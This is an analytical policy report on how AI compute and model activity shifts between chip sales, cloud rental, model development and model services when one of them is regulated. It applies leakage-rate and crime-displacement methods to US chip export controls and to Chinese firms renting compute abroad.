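# How AI activity moves between chips, clouds and models when one of them is regulated

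## What are the layers of AI oversight, and what counts as displacement between them?

Governments can oversee AI at several points along its supply chain: where companies sell chips, where data centers rent out computing power, where developers train models, and where people use them. Displacement occurs when a rule restricts activity at one of these points and some of that activity continues through another. For example, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, could not lawfully buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips but gained the use of about 2,300 of them by renting from a company in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal at the time.

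### The four layers

A layer is a point in the supply chain where a rule can apply. The lowest layer is the sale of chips, by designers such as Nvidia and by the server builders and distributors that buy from them. The customer gets a physical machine and can run anything on it, but has to provide a building, electricity and engineers. Sellers don't see what happens to a machine after it ships, so rules at this layer have most of their effect before the sale.

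The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These set out which goods, software and technology need a licence before anyone exports them, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. The restrictions on advanced AI chips apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under US arms embargo, even if the chips are shipped elsewhere. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries on the list, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Licences can also carry conditions. For certain chip sales to China, a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026) caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what US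 customers receive and requires the buyer to screen out unauthorized remote users.

BIS decides which chips count as advanced mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations a chip can perform per second at its peak, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia's H100, a standard data-center chip, can perform about 990 trillion such operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (2 × 990 × 8). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the precise figure as 15,832. That is more than three times the main control's threshold of 4,800, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). "Aggregate TPP" is the sum of the TPPs of a group of chips.

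A common alternative to TPP is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a mixed stock of chips as a number of H100s. Using the TPP figures listed by National Law Review, one B200 chip from the newer Blackwell generation (36,000 TPP) equals about 2.3 H100e, and a server rack with 72 of them equals about 164. The conversion is rough because TPP doesn't measure memory or the speed of the links between chips, both of which matter for training large models. Estimates based on other measures will therefore differ somewhat.

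The next layer is cloud rental. A compute provider owns or operates data centers and lets customers run their own software on the chips inside. In this arrangement, called remote access, the customer needs a contract and a network connection but never takes possession of the hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers can help a regulator by securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers tell them, and cutting off customers who break the rules. Much of this starts from know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a supplier verifies who its customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the service. Banks have long used such checks to prevent money laundering.

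According to Heim and colleagues, a provider should be able to estimate from billing records and basic technical data how much computing a customer has used and whether the work is large-scale training or inference (running an existing model). The provider cannot tell from this information what data went into a model or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities. To find out, it would need access to the customer's code and data, which many customers will not hand over.

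The third layer is model development. The developer trains a model, which produces a very large set of numbers, usually called parameters or weights. A rule at this layer can require documentation, safety tests, or a report to the government when a training run passes a certain size. The most developed example is the EU's AI Act, which places most of its duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and brings it to market under its own name. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights and run them on suitable hardware, owned or rented. This is called self-hosting, and the developer does not supervise it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio now run compressed versions of such models on consumer machines, where no cloud provider supervises their use either.

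Most people use AI only through the fourth layer, the model service. The supplier keeps the model on its own computers and sends back answers through an app or a model API, which lets a customer's software submit requests automatically. The user needs an account and a way to pay, but no chips and very little expertise. Because the supplier sees every request, a rule or the supplier's own usage policy can require identity checks, logs of what users ask, refusal of certain requests, and the closing of accounts. Model services form a separate layer because their customers, unlike those who rent chips, cannot decide what runs on the hardware. Heim and colleagues separate ready-made model services from compute provision for the same reason.

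These are layers of activity, and a single company can operate in several. Google designs chips, rents out data centers, trains models and sells access to them. Heim and colleagues warn that such a firm should not be able to escape a rule on compute providers by calling its own use of compute internal.

At the other extreme, the chain is made up of separate companies, and each sees only a small part of it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that users know best what they will do with a system but may know nothing of flaws further back in the chain, and that no single party understands the whole. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see, usually just past its own contractual partners. This makes displacement hard to track, because a cloud provider that turns a customer away does not learn whether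 the customer gave up, bought its own servers or signed with another provider.

### Why one layer can stand in for another

Companies usually care more about getting computing power or a capable model than about how they get it. A company that trains models needs computing power, and a chip performs the same calculations whether the company owns or rents it. A company that wants a chatbot for its customers needs a good enough model, which it can get by paying for an API, self-hosting an open-weight model, or training its own. It can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, which passes on some of the stronger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost of developing them from scratch. Each complete way of obtaining computing power or model capability is a route, and some routes draw on more than one layer. Self-hosting, for instance, requires both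 a developer's weights and chips to run them on.

The substitutes are imperfect, and they do not work equally well in both directions. A developer training a leading model cannot replace 10,000 chips with an API, and a three-person firm that relies on an API would find owning servers a poor replacement. How many users switch depends on price, delay, quality and the expertise required, which vary widely between a national AI champion and a hobbyist.

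*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a rule on only one stage of computing, training or inference, is adequate if most of the regulated activity happens at that stage and developers can shift only a limited amount of computing between the two. If either condition fails, activity moves to the other stage, and a rule on either stage alone is inadequate. Hardware is a special case in this argument because training and inference both run on chips, so a hardware rule can still reach a developer who moves work between them.

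The same reasoning applies to layers, and it explains why so many proposals start with chips. All AI runs on hardware, but some of that hardware is outside a given regulator's control, and a rule on chips reaches only the chips and uses it covers. In a 2024 paper on governing computing power, quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Sastry and colleagues expect actors under pressure to smuggle chips, use uncontrolled ones or turn to the cloud in the short term, and later to make do with larger numbers of weaker chips.

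### What counts as displacement

In this report, displacement means activity that continues through another layer because a rule restricted the first. This excludes activity that stops, stays in the same layer, or changes layers for another reason, though each of these can look very similar in the data.

Displacement is most often confused with growth that would have happened anyway. Suppose that after a new chip rule, the firms it restricts increase their rentals abroad from 100 units to 200, while comparable firms not subject to the rule increase theirs by 60 percent. About 60 of the 100 extra units would probably have appeared without the rule, so only the other 40 are candidates for displacement. Real cases rarely offer such a clean comparison. National Law Review observes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ranks of AI chip importers after the United States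 tightened controls on China, and attributes much of this to data centers built to serve Chinese customers. That may well be right, but import rankings alone cannot establish it, because the same chips could have served local demand or customers from elsewhere, or been smuggled into China.

Moving to another country within the same layer is relocation, which also differs from displacement. A customer that leaves an American cloud provider for a less demanding one abroad is still renting. Heim and colleagues see this migration as a central threat to their proposal, and they want many countries to adopt the same oversight in response. A buyer likewise stays at the chip layer if it obtains chips through a third country, known as chip diversion, or has a foreign factory make chips to its own design. A chip buyer that switches to renting abroad changes both country and layer, which is one reason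 people lump these cases together. Relocation calls for extending the same rule to more countries, but displacement requires a different rule for a different supplier, who may never have dealt with the regulator before.

Finally, some activity simply stops. A start-up drops its project, or trains a smaller model than it had planned. The rule has then reduced the activity, which may be what the regulator wanted or an unintended side effect, but nothing has moved. Abandonment is hard to prove because it looks the same as a move to a place where nobody measures the activity. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that regulation often pushes risk into less visible areas with weaker monitoring, so the regulator sees an improvement when the risk has only moved. His argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, and a fall in regulated activity does not always mean an equal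 rise elsewhere. The size of the rise relative to the fall, called the leakage rate, has to be measured.

Displaced activity can also do more or less harm than before. A user who moves from an API to a self-hosted model escapes monitoring, while one who moves from owned servers to a cloud with KYC checks becomes easier to monitor.

### Avoidance, evasion and the ground in between

Whether activity has moved is a separate question from whether the move was legal. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the term "avoision", meaning conduct on the line between legal avoidance and illegal evasion, to the EU's AI Act. Under the paper's definition, a behavior counts as avoision only if it obeys the letter of the law, defeats the law's purpose in some way, and makes economic sense compared with complying. The last condition is easy to meet. Estimates cited in the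 paper put the cost of compliance as high as €400,000 for some systems, and fines for breaking the Act can reach €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue, so a firm has a financial reason to escape the Act's duties without openly breaking the law.

Yew and colleagues sort the possibilities by how much of the law the firm escapes:

- A firm can try to stay outside the law's scope altogether. It might run its AI abroad and have a person there make the final decision about a European customer, then argue that no AI output was used in the EU.
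- It can claim an exemption. The Act relaxes some duties for models under a free and open-source licence, though not for those it considers a systemic risk, and a firm could publish weights while withholding what others need to make real use of them.
- It can accept that the law applies but aim for a lighter category. A system for schools would face the Act's high-risk rules, so a firm might market it as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education.

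The open-source case is the closest to displacement between layers, because a developer who publishes weights shifts use from a service it supervises to hardware it does not. These cases are still mostly predictions. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is little documented avoision of the AI Act so far, and they rely on precedents from other industries. Chrysler, for instance, designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck and face weaker environmental requirements.

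Displacement between layers can be lawful avoidance, illegal evasion, or contested avoidance, which falls between the two. Lawful avoidance covers moves that the text of the rule clearly permits, such as buying a chip that falls below the control threshold. Illegal evasion covers moves that the text clearly forbids, and it usually depends on concealment, such as naming a false end user on the export papers or using a shell company to hide a Chinese parent. In contested avoidance, the firm believes, or at least argues, that the rule does not cover its conduct, and the regulator disagrees.

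Renting chips abroad has become the leading example of contested avoidance. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In October 2023 BIS began to require a licence for chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether this included chips whose computing power the entity would only rent. In November 2026 it issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on data centers abroad that serve companies from D:5 countries or Macau. Alongside the new restrictions, BIS took the position that the 2023 wording had already covered a data center's chips if a restricted company remotely used more than half of their computing power. It urged companies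 in violation to report themselves.

Law firms doubt the agency's claims about past rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls them "contestable". WilmerHale adds that BIS had backed a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, which would be odd if it already had that authority. The bill has not become law. Unless a court settles the matter, an account of displacement can reasonably classify the same 2025 rental contract as either lawful avoidance or a violation.

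The legal status of a move also affects how much anyone can learn about it. Lawful rentals leave contracts, invoices and sometimes press releases. Smugglers try to leave no records, and firms whose moves are legally contested have had good reason to disclose less since November 2026. Any count of displaced activity will therefore tend to be most complete for lawful moves.

Four routes between the layers have attracted most of the attention:

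| Route | Layer regulated | Layer moved to |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips abroad | Chip sale | Cloud rental |
| Buying chips to avoid checks on cloud customers | Cloud rental | Chip sale |
| Self-hosting an open-weight model | Model service | Model development (for the weights), plus owned or rented chips |
| Distilling a rival's model | Chip sale, sometimes also model service | A rival's model service, whose outputs become training data |

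## How much of a rule's effect is lost when activity moves?

When activity moves by any of these routes, a rule may still achieve most of its purpose or almost none of it, depending on how much activity reappears elsewhere and how useful it is to the people who moved it. Both are hard to observe for AI, but climate economists and criminologists have long studied similar problems, and much of their method applies here.

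### The leakage rate

When a country taxes carbon, some of its steel production may move to a country that doesn't, and the emissions move too. Economists call this carbon leakage. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the UN's climate science panel, defines it as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. The same ratio works for AI rules:

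L = rise in activity elsewhere caused by the rule ÷ fall in activity in the regulated layer

If a chip rule cuts purchases by 100 units and causes the same firms to rent 30 more units, L is 0.3, or 30 percent. L is 0 if no activity has moved and 1 if all of the lost activity has reappeared elsewhere.

Emissions can leak even if no factory moves. The IPCC notes that climate policies reduce demand for fossil fuels, which lowers their price and encourages other countries to burn more. Chip rules could have a similar effect, since chips that a seller cannot ship to restricted firms become available to other buyers. Those extra sales complicate measurement, but they count as displacement here only if the restricted firms end up using the chips.

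Measured rates of carbon leakage vary a lot. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) estimates a median of about 3 percent but an average of 14 percent for manufacturing sectors across many countries. Rates are far higher than typical in small open economies and in emission-intensive sectors such as basic metals. *Addressing Carbon Leakage*, a guide from the sustainability think tank IISD, cites averages of 25 percent from the International Monetary Fund and 13 percent from the OECD, both based on historical data. These numbers can't be applied to AI, but they suggest that leakage depends on the particular rule and market, and that an average over many rules would be a poor guide to any one of them.

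Bitcoin mining is closer to AI because miners also run specialized chips in data centers. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) finds that bans in some places would increase global emissions, which means a leakage rate above 1. The paper names two conditions that make leakage worse: strong foreign competitors, and a product so uniform that customers can't tell where it was made. Both describe bitcoin well, and the second describes computing power at least partly. A ban can raise emissions even if the total amount of mining stays the same, if miners move to a place with dirtier electricity.

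### Adjusting for the quality of the substitute

In the leakage rate, every displaced unit counts the same as the unit it replaced, which is often wrong for AI. A customer who rents chips instead of owning them may pay more, wait longer, worry about losing access, or hesitate to put sensitive data on someone else's machine. The quality factor, q, corrects for this. It is the usefulness of a displaced unit relative to an original one, so at q = 0.9, ten displaced units do the work of nine originals.

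Suppose a rule reduces activity in the regulated layer by F, and users recover L × F elsewhere. Each recovered unit is worth q original units, so the net reduction is F − (L × q × F), and the share of the intended effect that survives is 1 − L × q.

For example, say a rule removes 100,000 H100e from the firms it restricts, and they recover 60,000 H100e by other routes at q = 0.9. The recovered computing power is worth 54,000 original H100e. The firms have lost the equivalent of 46,000, so 46 percent of the intended effect survives. This table gives the surviving share for other values:

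| Leakage rate (L) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 91% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 73% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 46% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 55% | 19% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 40% | −8% | −20% |

At a leakage rate of 0.3, at least 70 percent of the effect survives even if the substitutes are perfect, so a regulator doesn't need a precise estimate of q. At 0.9, the result depends mostly on q. More than half of the effect survives if the substitutes are half as useful, but only a tenth survives if they are just as good. A negative result means that the restricted users have more useful capacity than they would have without the rule. That would be unusual, but it could happen if, for example, their government responded by heavily subsidizing replacements.

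A rule can still work when its leakage rate, L, is above 1. If each substitute is half as useful as the original, a firm needs two to replace each unit it lost, so the rule's effect disappears only when L reaches 2. H100e already adjusts for the raw speed of different chips, so q should cover only other differences, such as memory, the links between chips, price, delay and the risk of losing access.

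q also depends on what the user wants to do. Chips scattered over dozens of data centers can handle customers' requests nearly as well as chips in one building, but they may be much less useful for a single large training run. A rule that leads a company to scatter its chips could therefore seriously hinder the training of its next model while having little effect on its chatbot.

When users take several routes, each route has its own L and q, and the losses add up. The 60,000 H100e in the example might consist of 40,000 rented abroad at q = 0.95 and 20,000 smuggled at q = 0.8, together worth the same 54,000. Stopping the smuggling would raise the surviving share from 46 to 62 percent, as long as the smugglers' customers didn't start renting instead.

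Usefulness to the user is the right measure for a rule meant to deny computing power, but if a rule is meant to keep AI use under supervision, the regulator should care more about harm. Someone who leaves a monitored API for a self-hosted model may get worse answers and still become more dangerous. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette 2009), a guide for US police, similarly distinguishes "benign" displacement, where the new crime does less harm than the old one, as when robbers turn to petty theft, from "malign" displacement, which makes matters worse. For a rule about supervision, the harm of a displaced unit relative to an original one can replace q in the formula, and it can quite plausibly exceed 1.

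The formula also applies to only one point in time. Firms need time to find suppliers and sign contracts, so L may start near zero and rise for years. Even a rule that eventually leaks completely will have delayed its targets and raised their costs. 1 − L × q leaves out both effects unless the analyst calculates it separately for each period.

### How criminologists measure displacement

Critics of local crime prevention often object that the crime will simply move around the corner. To test this, Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, developed the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It compares three areas: a target area A, where the intervention takes place; an area B, usually a ring around A, to which crime might move; and a control area C, which resembles A but which the intervention doesn't affect.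 Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, gives the formula, where 0 means before the intervention and 1 means after:

WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) ÷ (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

Suppose crimes fall from 200 to 100 in the target area, from 100 to 95 in the surrounding ring, and from 1,000 to 800 in the control area. Judging by the control area, crime would have fallen by 20 percent without the intervention, to 160 in the target area and 80 in the ring. The intervention therefore prevented 60 crimes in the target area, but the ring had 15 more than expected, so some crime appears to have moved there even though crime fell in all three areas. The formula gives 0.01875 ÷ −0.075, or −0.25.

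This equals the leakage rate with a minus sign (15 ÷ 60 = 0.25) whenever the control area correctly predicts what would have happened without the intervention. A value between 0 and −1 means that displacement cancelled part of the gain, and a value below −1 means that it cancelled more than all of it. A positive value means that crime also fell in places the intervention didn't target, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

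Cahill warns that the quotient is only descriptive, and that Bowers and Johnson designed it to detect possible displacement, not to measure its absolute size. She applied it to public housing redevelopment in Washington and Milwaukee, using rings of 1,000 and 2,000 feet around each site. The Washington sites showed fairly consistent diffusion of benefits, while Milwaukee's results were mixed and included some displacement.

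An AI version could compare the chips that restricted firms buy (A) with the chips they rent (B), both measured in H100e. A control would be harder to find than in crime studies, which can use one control area because A and B contain the same kind of activity. Chip purchases and rentals may grow at different rates even without a rule, so each would need its own comparison. The comparison firms also have to be unaffected by the rule, and they won't be if they buy the chips that restricted firms could not.

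Guerette advises against making B too large, because a real shift can be too small to notice in the total. The roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech rented in Jakarta would be hard to see in figures for the global cloud market but obvious in one Indonesian provider's records.

### Why total displacement should not be assumed

The largest body of evidence on crime displacement concerns situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or less rewarding, for example through better locks or stricter identity checks. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations that had looked for displacement or diffusion in some form. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, which describes their data, they selected these from more than 200 evaluations, and two reviewers independently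 recorded whether the evidence was consistent with either effect. Many evaluations examined several forms of displacement, which produced more than 570 separate examinations:

| Form | What the offender changes | Examinations | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offense | Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | Victim or object | 80 | 33% | 24% |
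| Tactical | Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal | Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement occurred in about a quarter of the examinations, and diffusion was just as common. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the spatial effects with the original gain. Where displacement occurred in these studies, it was smaller on average than the gain.

These percentages show how often researchers saw signs of displacement, not how much crime moved, so they are not leakage rates. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds that many of the studies had designs too weak to support confident conclusions, and that the numbers are only a general guide.

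The high overall share of diffusion also comes largely from the spatial cases, which correspond to relocation in AI, such as a move from one country's cloud to another's. A change of layer is more like a change of method or target. Across the four non-spatial forms, displacement appeared in 28 percent of examinations and diffusion in 17 percent. Total displacement still looks like a poor default assumption, but the evidence for diffusion is weaker for changes of layer, which matter most for this topic.

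Other reviews reach similar conclusions about police work and larger areas. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) calls displacement "far from inevitable" and finds that benefits are more likely to spread to nearby areas than crime is to move there. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, which covers 43 studies of areas larger than a crime hot spot, also finds that displacement is uncommon.

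Guerette explains this by noting that offenders move only if the reward justifies the extra risk and effort, and that many don't know where else to go or lack the skills for another type of crime. A casual shoplifter won't cross town just because the local supermarket has installed better security. When police and street closures disrupted a prostitution market in London, many of the women gave up the trade. They had entered it because it was an easy way to make money. Diffusion can occur because offenders overestimate how far a crackdown extends. Similarly, a cloud provider that is unsure how far an AI rule reaches might turn away customers it could lawfully serve.

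Hobbyists and small firms may behave like the casual shoplifter, but a national AI champion has money, lawyers and engineers, and probably rents computing power already. It is closer to the offenders Guerette considers most likely to switch: those with strong motivation, a financial goal and familiarity with the alternatives. So the crime studies are no reason to expect a low leakage rate for large AI developers, but they do put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a rule merely moves the problem. Paz, for instance, writes that harm can increase elsewhere "with greater intensity" after regulation, which would require a harm-weighted leakage rate above 1.

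### When activity moves between training and inference

Leakage also occurs between stages of computing, where the regulated quantity and its substitute are harder to compare. Several governments have used training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, to decide which developers face extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26 FLOP. According to *Beyond Training*, neither threshold counts the computing power a model uses after training.

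A developer can stay below such a threshold and still produce a very capable model. *Beyond Training* lists four methods from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos. Three are ways to build the model: fine-tuning a smaller existing model (training it further on selected data), reusing components of other models, and expanding an existing model. The fourth is to spend more computing power on inference, for instance by letting the model reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. The paper gives a hypothetical example of an ability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training but only 10^24 with enough extra inference. It gives no source for these numbers, so they can't be used to estimate the size of the loophole.

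Similar controls at either stage give comparable coverage if the paper's two conditions hold: most activity takes place at the regulated stage, and developers can shift only a limited amount of computing to the other stage. For example, a regulator could check the identity of customers who rent chips for training, or of customers who send requests to the finished model. Two controls with comparable coverage can still both be weak.

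Activity can also move from inference back to training. A developer facing limits on inference could fine-tune the model to need less computing power per answer. The limit on how much activity can shift caps the leakage rate, L, and the concentration of activity at one stage ensures that the rule covers enough to be worth having.

How far a developer can substitute inference for training probably depends on how many people use the model. In the paper's illustration, the developer saves about 10^26 FLOP of training. If each answer then requires an extra 10^15 FLOP (an assumed figure), the developer can produce about 100 billion answers before the extra inference uses up the saving. Someone who needs a few thousand excellent answers would use very little extra compute, while a company with hundreds of millions of daily users would use up the saving within months or sooner. A training threshold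 may therefore lose the most effect for specialized uses with few queries, some of which could be among the most dangerous.

Capable models can fall below a threshold without any displacement. *Beyond Training* estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls by roughly a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 10^24 in two years, which would put it below the EU's threshold even if its developer changed nothing in response to the law. The threshold would lose much of its effect, although L would be zero.

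### The data problem

Calculating a leakage rate requires knowing what would have happened without the rule, which nobody can observe. Errors here matter most in a fast-growing market. Suppose that the worked example came from these figures, in H100e per year:

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Without the rule (unobserved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought by restricted firms | 120,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
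| Obtained by other routes | 20,000 | 90,000 | 30,000 |

The true fall in purchases is 100,000 and the true rise elsewhere is 60,000, so L is 0.6 and 46 percent of the effect remains at q = 0.9. An analyst who compares only the first two columns finds a fall of 70,000 and a rise of 70,000, so L appears to be 1 and only 10 percent of the effect appears to remain. Ignoring growth makes the fall look too small and the rise too large, and both errors make the rule look less effective than it is.

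Concealment has the opposite effect. If half of the 60,000 displaced H100e are hidden behind shell companies or false export papers, an analyst who estimates the counterfactual perfectly will still calculate L as 0.3 and conclude that 73 percent survives. Guerette raises the same problem for crime, since offenders may move to jurisdictions that share no data or switch to offenses that victims rarely report. This may partly explain the low rates of displacement in the crime studies.

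Better research design can help with the counterfactual. *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, which draws on a policing experiment in Minneapolis, argues that conventional evaluations are poorly suited to finding displacement, partly because researchers design them to detect the main effect of an intervention. It proposes designing studies specifically for displacement. For a chip rule, this would mean recording how much computing capacity restricted firms rent before the rule takes effect and following the same firms afterwards, because a regulator who starts collecting rental data only when displacement becomes a concern has no baseline.

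Measuring concealed activity requires other evidence, such as court cases, leaked contracts or gaps between the number of chips a company makes and the number that known buyers hold. Estimates of the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad, and of the chips smuggled into China, can have both kinds of error, so a range is more informative than a single number. In the example, an analyst unsure about both growth and concealment might put L anywhere between 0.3 and 1, and the surviving effect between 10 and 73 percent. That range is too wide to decide whether the rule is worth its cost, but a good estimate of how fast the restricted firms would have grown would narrow it considerably.

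## Did US chip controls push Chinese AI developers to rent computing power abroad?

Chinese AI companies rent computing power abroad, probably equivalent to around a million Nvidia H100 chips. US chip controls are likely the main reason for the best-documented of these rentals, but nobody has the data to say how much of the total would have happened without the controls. Several companies train models abroad on chips they are not allowed to buy, which suggests that the controls led them to rent. But there could be other reasons, since AI developers everywhere rent computing power and the Chinese government also limits Nvidia chips.

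### From the 2022 controls to the rush of 2026

BIS released its first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022, covering advanced computing chips and computers that contain them (*Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). Until then, Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's A100, a leading data-center chip of the time. Aqib Zakaria estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), written for the policy newsletter ChinaTalk, that they had bought roughly 198,000 of them.

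The 2022 rule restricted chips according to their arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links, left the arithmetic speed almost unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Chinese customers bought about 237,500 of them in a year. BIS restricted both chips in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed but enough memory bandwidth to be very good at inference. Chinese customers bought nearly 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025.

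ChinaTalk's figures, added up by period, give the following picture of legal purchases from Nvidia and its rival AMD:

| Period | Main chips | H100e bought | H100e per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to October 2022 | A100 | 63,000 | 31,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800, H800 | 155,000 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 245,000 | 163,000 |

China's legal purchases grew fivefold after the first rule and then held roughly steady, though the world market grew much faster. For the first two and a half years, then, the table doesn't support National Law Review's claim that demand "plummeted" in China as it rose in neighboring countries.

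The table also suggests that displacement should have started after October 2023, when the pressure to rent became serious. A company that could buy an H800 in early 2023 had little reason to rent an H100 in Malaysia. The pressure grew stronger after April 2025.

Experts saw the gap long before that. In February 2023, Welch and Schneider published a conversation with the historian Chris Miller and Lennart Heim, later the lead author of *Governing Through the Cloud*, in which the group discussed how export controls could apply to cloud computing (*Compute and the Future of US-China Relations*). The Biden administration proposed KYC checks for cloud customers in January 2024, and its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 took limited steps toward restricting cloud access. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, before it took effect (Tan 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling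 Cloud Compute*). It later allowed sales of the H200 to China but continued to bar sales of the newer Blackwell chips.

US officials turned their attention back to renting in the summer of 2026. In July the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and using it remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Within days, the enforcement arm of BIS began listing the countries where Chinese firms rent chips, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

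By November, Chinese companies expected new restrictions. On November 12, Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported, citing three unnamed people, that the companies were trying to secure Nvidia capacity outside China. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in capacity, and some companies had contacted data-center operators about reserving it. Smaller labs were considering similar steps, including approaching large rental providers in Southeast Asia.

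The immediate cause was a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. The New York Times had reported that US authorities considered the former executive a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this, and Reuters could not verify it. The companies feared that the scandal would help the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to regulate such rentals, pass the Senate. Alibaba's shares fell by as much as 7.1 percent that day, and those of the model developers Z.AI and MiniMax fell by at least 7 percent, so investors evidently placed a high value on access to foreign chips.

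BIS released its own rule on remote access three days later, and the rule also applies to existing rentals after a 90-day grace period. The press report describes mostly inquiries and internal discussions, not signed contracts. It is good evidence that companies react to the prospect of a rule, but it doesn't show how much capacity they added.

### Why companies treated renting as lawful

US export law regulates the movement of goods, software and technology. Under the older BIS guidance that WilmerHale quotes, renting out computing capacity didn't count as movement. The chips move only once, when the seller ships them to the data center.

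The October 2023 rules covered shipments of chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. That clearly included chips for a Chinese company's own data center in Singapore, but it was less clear whether it included chips for a Malaysian-owned data center with a Chinese tenant. Read narrowly, the wording meant the chips were for the Malaysian owner, who bought and kept them, while a broader reading made them for the tenant, who would use them.

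Companies had other reasons besides the older guidance to prefer the narrow reading. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the 2022 and 2023 controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy and manufacture advanced chips, and did not mention using them remotely. When BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, it said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited services offering remote use, according to National Law Review. Tan believes BIS could have attached conditions on cloud use to its chip export licences, but it generally did not.

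The law was simpler for rentals inside the United States. A chip in a Texas data center does not leave the country when it is rented, so the rental needs no export license. Tan adds that even a foreign company's US subsidiary can buy chips for use in the United States without a license.

In May 2026 Tan called renting "perfectly legal", whether the data center was in a third country or in the United States. BIS now disputes this for some of the overseas rentals. But the companies' understanding at the time matters more than BIS's later interpretation in explaining why they rented. Companies that couldn't buy chips believed they could lawfully rent them, and probably planned accordingly.

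### The documented rentals

Public information about individual rentals comes mostly from journalists. The main cases are these, with H100e calculated from the chips' TPP:

| Customer | Provider or place | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | A company in Jakarta, Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | 5,200 |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | 34,000 |
| ByteDance | Oracle, in Johor, Malaysia | No confirmed number | Unknown |
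| Alibaba | Megaspeed, in Malaysia | No confirmed number | Unknown |
| Moonshot AI (alleged) | Unnamed party in Thailand | No confirmed number | Unknown |

INF Tech used its chips to train AI systems for finance and science. The Wall Street Journal, which made the case public in November 2025, reported that the Jakarta company had already found its Chinese customer when it bought the servers. Tencent's $1.2 billion contract followed in December 2025.

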